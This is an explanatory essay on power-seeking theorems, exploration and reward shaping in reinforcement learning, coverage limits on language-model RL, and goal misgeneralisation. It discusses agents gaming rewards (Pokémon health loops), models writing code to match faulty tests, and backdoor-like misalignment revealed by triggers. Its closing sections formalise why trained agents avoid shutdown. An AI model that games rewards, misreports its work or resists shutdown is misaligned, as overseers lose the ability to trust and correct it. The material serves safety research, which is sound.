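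For an agent that always finds the best result, they prove that leaving the first room is best under at least three times as many orderings of the item weights as staying. A player who stays ends with a key or with nothing, while a player who leaves can end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the key has the highest weight, swapping its weight with that of any other item makes an outcome outside the first room more valuable. With four different positive weights, the key has the highest weight in six of the 24 possible orderings, and another item does in the other 18.

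The proof must also cover players who end with an empty inventory, which can happen inside or outside the first room. It assumes that the agent picks at random among equally good final screens, and that the vast majority of empty-inventory screens can only appear after the player has left the first room. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody has counted the screens to check the second.

The factor of 3 is a minimum. Turner and Tadepalli say that a player who explores a few more rooms can end with both a sword and a key. Item weights add up, so if both weights are positive, the pair is worth more than the key alone, and an ideal agent would leave for all 24 orders. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that gives each final screen its own value. The factor is then the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They expect this factor to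 be very large.

DQN, a Q-learning program with a neural network, is their example of a process that designers cannot redirect. They argue that DQN never gets the first key, which the player needs in order to leave the room, so it receives zero reward and learns the same policy whatever the item weights are. If DQN never gets the key, this conclusion follows from the proof about two training runs that share their random numbers, because the probability p of ever receiving a different reward is zero.

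Turner and Tadepalli inferred the premise from published scores. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average of 0 for DQN on Montezuma's Revenge, the same as for random play. But this average comes from 30 episodes played after training with the best network from training. DQN may have reached the key by chance during training without learning to get it again. When the test episodes began at points taken from a human player's game, DQN averaged 50 points and random play 25, so DQN could get a little reward when a human had already played part of the way.

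*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) provides more direct evidence about training. After 50 million frames, its DQN agent without an exploration bonus had seen two rooms. If leaving the first room requires the key, this agent must have picked up the key at least once, so item rewards can enter DQN's training data. The evidence is still consistent with these rewards being too rare for DQN to learn a policy that collects them.

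With a bonus based on estimated visit counts, the agent in the same study saw 15 rooms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports a similar gain with a stronger program, Rainbow. It consistently reached 2,500 points with bonuses but did poorly with random exploratory actions.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider a hypothetical learner that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right, where there is a sword. They assume that the learner knows how to fetch the sword and that all weights are positive and different. If the learner's policy stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights then sends the learner out to get the sword, so it is simply retargetable. This conditional argument is sound but, oddly, the swap matters only if the learner can end with just one of the items.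 A learner that could end with both would leave the first room under either order.

Their last example is Go-Explore, the program that returns to earlier situations before exploring further. They call it "probably" good at exploring with sparse item rewards, and so even more retargetable. This is speculation, since they did not train it on permuted weights. Go-Explore's high scores show that it can reach many rooms under the game's ordinary reward, but that reward gives points for picking up items and opening doors along the way. A reward given only for the final inventory would remove these points, which act as milestones. This could seriously hurt Go-With-Uncertainty, which chooses among copies of the game by their scores. All copies would tie until the end, and the search would have to rely on its measure of unfamiliarity.

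### Biased processes, imitation and rewards for actions

A process that always ends at N is not retargetable, since permuting the rewards has no effect. A process that always ends at F1 also ignores the reward, but it satisfies the definition because no reward function makes it end at N. There is therefore nothing to redirect, and the far outcomes are favoured over N by any factor. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent that picks outcomes at random, regardless of reward, is trivially retargetable for the same reason.

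Badly designed shaping can produce this kind of bias. If it adds a permanent bonus of more than 1 for every right turn, the best policy goes to the room for all four reward functions, including the one that rewards N. This policy goes there far more often than a full-reach learner's would and follows the task reward less closely. If the permanent bonus is only 0.05, the outcome counts as near when the reward is on N, even though the agent makes 19 right turns on the way. Testing whether a policy follows the reward therefore requires checking which outcome it reaches and by what route, as well as which set the outcome belongs to.

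Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations and doesn't use a reward function. Turner gives it as an example of a process that changing the objective cannot redirect. If the demonstrator always turns wrong at the first fork, a perfect imitator doesn't go far under any of the four reward functions. If the demonstrator always walks to F2, the imitator goes far under all four but reaches the rewarded outcome under only one. The designers can still redirect the imitator by supplying different demonstrations. If reinforcement learning follows imitation, as in OpenAI's Minecraft agent, the reward does influence the policy, and the demonstrations help determine which rewards the agent finds.

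The result also depends on what the designers permute. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump, and suppose that the player dies unless it goes down. If the reward depends on the first action and differs for each one, going down is best for only one fifth of the orbit. A simple learner that tries actions for 100 rounds and explores at random with probability ε finds the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or 92% for ε = 0.1. This learner is retargetable with factor 4 away from going down.

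If the reward depends on the final screen instead, most reward functions favour screens that only a living player can reach, and the best first move is usually down. The same counting argument predicts early death in one case and survival in the other. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice, than retargetability over outcomes. Turner's claim about instrumental behaviour requires a process that designers can redirect among distant outcomes. If the process learns whichever immediate action they reward, that is not evidence that they can redirect it in this way.

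### Testing the criterion

Turner called the criterion testable. Nobody can train on every possible reward function, but researchers can permute a selection of rewards in a simulated environment and see whether the trained behaviour changes with them. If it doesn't change for reasonable objectives, Turner wrote, then any instrumental behaviour must have some other cause. He added that a sufficiently capable policy might pretend not to be redirectable, which would make the test misleading.

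A basic test would be to train a simulated robot to run along one axis of the floor, then move the reward to the other axis. The two directions are equally easy, so the policy should change direction to match. This would show whether training responds to the reward, but not whether it reaches difficult outcomes.

Turner suggested Minecraft for the harder case, with each reward function rewarding the agent for ending up in a different part of the map within a million blocks of the start. He predicted that weak agents would wander near the start wherever the reward was, while more competent ones would usually tame a horse and travel through the Nether, a separate region where one block of travel covers eight in the ordinary world. Most destinations are far away, so fast travel helps with most of the reward functions. The theorems don't formally cover this setting, because the player sees only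 part of the world and the reward depends on all of it, but the prediction is clear enough to test.

Montezuma's Revenge would allow a closer comparison with the theory. Researchers could train the same learner several times on each of the 24 orders of four item weights, with a fixed number of frames. They would record how often the policy leaves the first room and which items it ends with. They could repeat the experiment for a learner that explores by random actions, one with a novelty bonus and one that returns to earlier states.

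The experiment would have to specify how it uses shaping. Training without shaping would measure how far the learner reaches on its own. Keeping the same shaping for every order would test whether help designed for one item also works for others. Rewriting the shaping for each order would measure what designers can achieve with enough work. If Turner's claim is right, learners that do well without shaping should also stay redirectable for more of the orders when the shaping is fixed. It would count against the claim if such learners found the distant items but kept pursuing the same one after the weights changed.

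No one appears to have published such an experiment. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies Theorem 3.6 to reward functions consistent with a policy's behaviour in training, but it is entirely theoretical. For small environments, Jin and colleagues' guarantee can take the place of an experiment. Apart from a small chance that exploration fails, their learner with an error of at most 0.1 would end at the rewarded outcome in the corridor at least 90% of the time, so the procedure is retargetable there with factor 3.

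Existing experiments with larger programs usually change the learner or the game and leave each game's reward as it is. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, for instance, also tested a different learning program, A3C, on 60 Atari games. A3C failed to score at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without an exploration bonus and in 10 with it. The bonus helped A3C learn more of the games without game-specific shaping. But the games differ in their rules, screens, controls and rewards, so the improvement doesn't show whether A3C could learn to pursue a different outcome within any one game.

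## How pretrained language models reach rare outcomes with less shaping

Most of the programs discussed so far began training with no knowledge of their game. A language model begins reinforcement learning after it has been pretrained to predict text. Each token, or piece of text, that it writes is an action, and the state is everything written so far. Because of pretraining, its starting policy already favours valid algebra and working code over random symbols. A solution to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, but developers can often train with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

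The corridor shows why a better starting policy helps so much. An agent that makes the correct turn half the time at each of the 20 forks reaches the room about once in a million episodes. If it starts out making the correct turn 90% of the time, it gets there in 12% of episodes. The designers can then reward a far outcome without adding a bonus for any of the turns.

Some far outcomes may still be much easier to learn than others. Suppose this agent, once in the room, picks F1 98% of the time and F2 and F3 1% of the time each. It ends at F1 about once in eight episodes and at F2 about once in 820. If the designers move the reward from F1 to F2, the agent needs about a hundred times as many episodes to reach its first success, although both outcomes are equally far away. How easily designers can redirect a pretrained model therefore depends on what it already tends to do.

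### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the probability that a pretrained model already gives to successful answers or action sequences before reinforcement learning. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling many answers. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 samples. For a model with a 1 in a billion chance per attempt, that figure is about one in a million. Both models would almost certainly fail a single attempt, but only the first is likely to produce a success in 1,000 samples that training can reinforce.

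Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test, so a model can improve at small k while getting worse at large k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Better text prediction doesn't guarantee better coverage of good responses. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a model's coverage profile relative to a source of good responses. It is the share of the source's responses that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the source does, so lower is better. They proved that a low share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best one, to work well. The usual measure of prediction error averages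 over all responses, so it can hide losses among rare good ones. When they trained models to find paths through graphs, prediction kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

### How the base model limits exploration

The base model is the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether clever exploration can make up for poor coverage. They count two costs separately: how many responses the model has to generate, and how many of those someone has to score. Their coverage coefficient is

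C = max π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

where π₀ is the base model, π\* is the best policy, and the maximum runs over all prompts x and responses y. Roughly speaking, C is the number of responses a learner has to draw from the base model before it sees a good one by chance.

Deliberate exploration can keep the number of scored responses low even when C is huge, but Foster and colleagues proved that it can still require a lot of computation. In their worst case, a single hidden response earns a high reward. To find it, the learner can either draw about C responses from the base model or search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes exponentially many attempts as the number of parameters grows. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, mainly collects scores for responses that differ from those already scored, and its running time grows polynomially with C.

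Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which limits how likely training can make a correct response, even if it finds one. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the best policy gives a response at most e^(R/β) times its starting probability, where R is the largest difference in reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a response that starts with a probability of one in a billion ends at no more than about one in 45,000, even after perfect training. Without the penalty, the only limit is the difficulty of finding the response.

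These results cover simplified models in which training adjusts only a final layer. This lets the learner infer the score of one response from the scores of similar ones, so it needs few scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) removes this advantage by considering a learner that sees only the scores of complete responses. The number of scores must then grow in proportion to C. With C/40 scores or fewer, there is always some task on which the learner has at most a 25% chance of seeing any reward.

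Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, extended the analysis to methods closer to those that developers use. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of scores their method needs to raise that probability to 1 − ε grows in proportion to 1/α + 1/ε, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how clearly the correct tokens stand out. With ε = 0.01, that sum is 1,100 for α = 1/1,000 and about a billion for α = 1/1,000,000,000. If the base model does little better than random guessing, the number of scores needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

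Rewards for individual steps remove this obstacle. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu showed that if the learner can check after each token whether the response is correct so far, the work needed grows only linearly with the response's length. An agent in the corridor that could check and retry each turn would need about 40 turns on average to reach the room, instead of a million episodes. In their simulations, step-by-step rewards raised the probability of responses that started near zero, while rewarding only the final answer left it near zero. Shaping therefore remains important for outcomes outside the base model's coverage, although pretraining replaces it where coverage is reasonable.

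### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model samples, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with their trained versions at many values of k, the number of samples per problem. They used Qwen and LLaMA models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

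The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already produce, and had lost some rarer solutions.

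Because a wrong argument can end in the right number, Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained some of the base models' success. They read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 that it solved. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. By contrast, one model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model consistently across the range of k.

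These findings describe particular training runs, and longer training might do more. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve, but later evidence on long training is mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each. Because 23.5% of its individual samples were already correct, these problems provide little evidence about rare solutions.

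In the same study, one training run continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper attributes the rise to a modest improvement in reasoning, on top of a larger effect from learning to format answers. The rise alone doesn't show whether the model solved problems it couldn't solve before, because accuracy would also rise if the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

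In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found evidence for both sides of the dispute. In their experiments with a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning selected among strategies the model had already learned and also improved them. Giving the model examples of diverse strategies before reinforcement learning made selection possible, while using harder problems during training led to improvement.

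Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised scores at large k as well. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They chose 20 problems near that limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a suitable range of problems. Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions included methods that the models had rarely or never sampled, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find such methods by itself.

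The most direct evidence about coverage comes from an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that changed coverage deliberately. Models received a reward only for producing a particular film quotation, not for coming close. Some models had first been trained to produce the quotation. The table shows how often models produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

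| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after practice | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The two rows for Qwen3-8B involve the same model and reward and differ only in what the model had learned beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes in its review of this research that one training objective can produce different outcomes depending on what pretraining has made available. For Turner's argument, this means a pretrained model can need no shaping for one target and a great deal for another of the same length.

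Coverage can let a model improve even when its reward carries no information. The film-quotation study also gave a mathematics model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its test scores rose. Random rewards most often reinforced the answers the model already gave most often, and many of those were correct. Higher scores after training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from its reward. Under similar treatment, another model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics.

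### When every sample scores zero

Many developers train language models with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt receives an advantage,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group,

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their average and every advantage is set to zero. The problem then gives the model nothing to learn from. With a success chance of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

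Pretrained language models often fail to solve a training problem even after many attempts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set when it had 32 attempts at each. The main remedies researchers have tried are easier tasks, partial credit, hints and exploration bonuses.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a map of ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long, and asked for the path to a named endpoint. The model never succeeded, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. When they added easier maps to the training data, with five paths of five points each, the model learned the original task too, with no change to the reward or the algorithm.

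The choice of easier task was critical. With two paths of five points, the model learned to check two paths and then guess. With five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Neither method worked on the larger map. In mathematics, Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems produced quick early gains but left more of the hard problems unsolved than training on the hard problems alone. They explain that training kept improving performance on problems that already gave rewards, which hindered progress on the rest. Easier tasks seem to help when they teach a method that also works on the hard task, and such tasks may be difficult to identify in advance.

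A model that can't reach the answer may still earn partial credit for good intermediate steps. In the film-quotation study, giving credit for near matches raised the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B to almost 50%. The study also trained a model on one problem from a mathematics competition and rewarded it for any of five correct intermediate results. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer earned a reward.

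The study presents this as evidence that partial credit can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. However, a success rate of 3.9% means about five correct answers in 128 samples, so the problem was already solvable under pass@128. In another version, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. Partial credit then taught it many of the intermediate steps, but it never produced the full answer.

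Some methods of giving partial credit fail when it is most needed. Prakash and Buvanesh tested two that score each step by how often a model succeeds when it finishes the solution from that point. On the large map, the model being trained never succeeded from any point, so every step scored zero. When stronger models finished the solutions, about half of the steps or more received a useful score, but the model being trained still failed and often began repeating characters.

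A hint, such as the opening of a correct solution, makes success more likely without changing the reward. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average reward on hard mathematics problems rose from 0.091 without a hint to 0.790 with the longest hint. The learner starts closer to the reward, as in the Montezuma's Revenge training that began partway through a demonstration.

The model must also learn to solve problems without the hint. Qu and colleagues train on each hard problem both with and without the beginning of a human-written solution. Given 16 attempts at each hard training problem, the model solved 10% more of them than with standard training. On recent competition problems, its single-attempt score was 58%, compared with 48% for the base model. They think this works because the model learns to continue from situations it can sometimes reach unaided. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement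 Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and rewards it for those likely to improve performance without help.

Exploration bonuses can reward a language model for unfamiliar responses, much as they reward a game-playing program for unfamiliar screens. Qu and colleagues tried a simple bonus for choosing each token more randomly. The randomness grew out of control, and the model solved no more of the hard problems than with ordinary training. Random tokens are a poor way to search for a long argument because one bad step can spoil the rest. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures how much a whole response differs from earlier ones in the model's internal representation, and reports significant improvements.

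Partial credit is reward shaping. Strictly speaking, so is an exploration bonus, although the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists intrinsic motivation, which includes such bonuses, as a separate approach. Easier tasks and hints are not shaping. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit for hints, which keep the reward the same and change only which answers the model samples.

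For Turner's argument, though, the knowledge that designers have to supply may matter more than whether they supply it as a reward. The opening of a solution is a useful hint for only one problem. A process that needs such a hint for every hard problem needs no shaping, but designers would have to write new hints each time they chose a new target. Counting only added rewards would make this process look easier to redirect than it is.

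### Two ways of playing Pokémon

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, requires many hours of exploring, talking to characters and winning battles. Players progress by defeating the leaders of eight gyms, each of whom awards a badge. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents from scratch to play roughly the first fifth of the game. To simplify the task, they started the agents after an early errand that requires backtracking.

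The agents received 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each new location they visited in an episode. They also received rewards for healing their Pokémon and raising its level. The standard agent defeated the first gym leader and reached the next area in 97% of test episodes, but defeated the second leader in only 27%.

Progress depended heavily on the details of these rewards. Without the reward for new locations, agents reached none of the milestones. When that reward was ten times larger, they explored almost constantly and rarely defeated the first gym leader. Agents that started with a different Pokémon, Bulbasaur, learned to exploit the health reward and never reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is. They were rewarded for every gain in health with no penalty for losses, so they could lose health and earn the reward again by regaining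 it, much as the bicycle agent collected repeated rewards by riding in circles. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) describe similar agents that got stuck in loops or kept opening menus, and they added safeguards against both. Their own agents learned to leave the house, find tall grass and win the first battle.

Language models have gone much further. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, on its own. A language model can read the dialogue and has probably seen descriptions of the game in its training data, so it starts with some idea of what a gym is and where to go next. The agents trained from scratch had to learn this through rewards for locations and events.

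Outside help makes some of these achievements harder to interpret. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes a program that isn't a language model and finished the game in under a week. It picked from a list of choices instead of working out every button press, which shortened the search, and the language model Claude Opus 5 supplied knowledge when it got stuck. Neither kind of help is a reward, but both reduced the need for exploration or shaping.

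Knowing the game doesn't make a model play efficiently either. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three language models earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue, a sister version of Red. The fastest, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames, about four times the human record, and the slowest took almost 12 times as long as the record. A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled near the start.

The comparison supports the idea that prior knowledge can replace a lot of shaping. It is a poor test of whether training can redirect a model, because a language model that plays from written instructions may not have learned the game through rewards, and someone can give it a new goal by changing the instructions.

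### Exploration among motives

A reward usually constrains what a model does more tightly than why it does it. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may write correct code because it is following the user's wishes, or because it pursues passing tests for its own sake. Both motives can produce the same code and so earn the same reward. A motive here is any internal tendency that guides a model's choices across many situations, whether or not the model has feelings.

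Training can explore different motives as well as different actions. When solving a coding problem, the model may reason about what the user needs in one attempt and about how to satisfy the grader in another. If both attempts succeed, training may reinforce the reasoning along with the code. Pretraining influences which motives appear at the start, as well as which solutions the model can find. A model that can reason about its own training might also influence what it explores, and so what training reinforces.

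More detailed rewards don't necessarily determine whether a model writes code to follow the user's wishes or just to pass the tests. Partial credit for each step of a program specifies the actions more closely, but a model could still take those steps for either reason. The difference may appear only when the tests contain a mistake. A model that follows the user's wishes might point out the mistake, while one that tries to pass the tests might write code to match it.

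## How a policy behaves in states that training never visited

If a coding model never encountered a faulty test during training, no reward has reinforced or discouraged how it handles one. Its response depends on what it learned in other situations.

A policy's behaviour in a rare state can therefore come from training in that state, or from generalisation, where the policy carries over behaviour it learned elsewhere. Exploration and reward shaping govern whether the learner reaches the state during training and which actions are reinforced there. They affect generalisation only indirectly, by changing what the learner picks up in the states it does visit.

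Suppose designers train an agent on only the first ten forks of the 20-fork corridor, with a reward for getting past the tenth. If the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each fork, the later entries stay at their starting values, and it will turn at random there. A neural network uses the same weights at every fork, so training on the first ten also affects its turn at the eleventh. If a green door happened to mark the correct turn at each of the first ten forks, the network might keep choosing green doors. It would then reach the room only if green doors also marked the correct turns at the other ten forks, regardless of the rewards in the room.

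### Why rewards in training leave the goal open

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to how people can do the same thing for different reasons.

Suppose the reward of 1 is on N, and the trained policy turns wrong at the first fork. This is optimal for the designers' reward function, but it would also be optimal if all four outcomes were worth 1, or if N were worth 5, F1 were worth 4 and the other two were worth nothing. An agent with the last of these goals would behave the same in training as an agent with the designers' goal. If placed in the room, however, it would pick F1, while the agent with the designers' goal would have no preference.

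Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an optimal policy's behaviour reveals about the reward function. Rewards in states the policy never visits can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the states it does visit. If N is worth 5, for instance, F1 cannot be worth 6, because an optimal policy would then have walked to the room. If the agent moves to an environment with very different reachable states, its past behaviour guarantees nothing about the rewards there. The result then depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others.

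*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment fits two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations while keeping its skills. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

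When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently in training runs with ten random seeds. The reward function was correct, but running right had earned just as much in training as going to the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding hazards. Armstrong and colleagues also tried their own company's method, which compared images from training with unlabelled images from the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for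 reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person chose the second, and after training on it the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Even "go to the end" describes the original agents imprecisely. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had generalised differently despite the same training.

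Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. No action leads from a level with the coin at the end to one with the coin in the middle, so the agent could not have achieved this by exploring, and the designers had to supply those levels.

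### When a few informative levels are too few

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why occasional training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may have no effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute then loses at most α in average return, or 0.01 when α = 1%. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return may end with such a policy.

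The table shows how many informative levels ordinary training needed. The first row comes from Langosco and colleagues. The other rows come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trained a simulated mouse in mazes.

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Substitute goal | Share of informative levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right | 2% greatly reduced the failure |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% needed |
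| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% was enough |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% needed |

Langosco and colleagues had also studied a version of Keys and Chests. Their agent trained with twice as many chests as keys and received a reward only for opening chests. When keys outnumbered chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake without any bonus for collecting them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target to learn because the agent encountered them more often than rewards.

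Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that replay levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret and are replayed more often. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were informative. The strongest worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of informative levels they tried, down to one in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return. When the same method had to estimate this from the best return seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent explored too little and rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible return and missed the informative levels.

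### New situations for language models

Language models can also generalise in unexpected ways, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites several examples. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues later reported that common remedies can hide this behaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model may then behave badly in a situation its developers did not think of, even if it behaves well in every situation they test.

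*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes how reliable metadata can silently control a model's behaviour even if all the labels are correct, a hazard that resembles the one in CoinRun. But because pretraining covers so much text, it is harder to tell which situations are new to a language model than which are new to an agent that has seen only one game.

### A shutdown choice in a new state

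Krakovna and Kramar ask whether someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict that it will avoid being shut down. They start with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained policy's action in each state visited in training has the highest expected return. For a CoinRun agent, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level.

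They then place the agent in a state that training never visited. One action shuts the agent down by moving it to a terminal state, where it collects that state's reward once and receives nothing more. Other actions lead to states that the agent can revisit indefinitely. Training visited none of these states, and all rewards are zero or positive.

Let T be the reward for the shutdown state and r the reward for one of the revisitable states. If the agent goes to the revisitable state and keeps returning, its discounted number of visits is

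V = P(there at step 1) + γP(there at step 2) + γ²P(there at step 3) + …

For a state one step away where the agent can simply stay, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

Suppose that V is greater than 1 and that shutting down is optimal. Then T must be at least V × r, so T is greater than r unless the goal gives zero to every state in question. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns r, while the revisitable state earns at least V × T, which is greater. The agent with the new goal therefore avoids shutdown.

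According to Krakovna and Kramar, the swap leaves the goal in the training-compatible set because it changes rewards only in states that training never visited. With n revisitable states, there are n such swaps, each moving the high reward T to a different state. Theorem 3.6, the counting result for orbits, implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

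When n = 9, the agent can reach any of nine rooms in one step and stay there forever. If one of the ten states (the nine rooms and shutdown) is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, there are ten possible goals. Shutdown is best only if the shutdown state is worth 1, so the agent avoids it under nine tenths of the goals. This share is a minimum. For example, if the ten states are worth 1 to 10 in some order and γ is 0.9, the agent earns at most 10 from shutdown and at least 90 from the best room, so it avoids shutdown under every order.

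### Does the agent have a goal?

The theorem assumes that the trained policy maximises some reward function. But the policy may be closer to a collection of habits, and a CoinRun agent's tendency to run right fits either description. The definition is also very strict, because if the policy makes a single avoidable mistake in a state visited during training, the set it defines excludes the designers' own reward function.

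Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit. They compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it followed a fixed rule based only on what is in front of it. They applied this method to artificially generated paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

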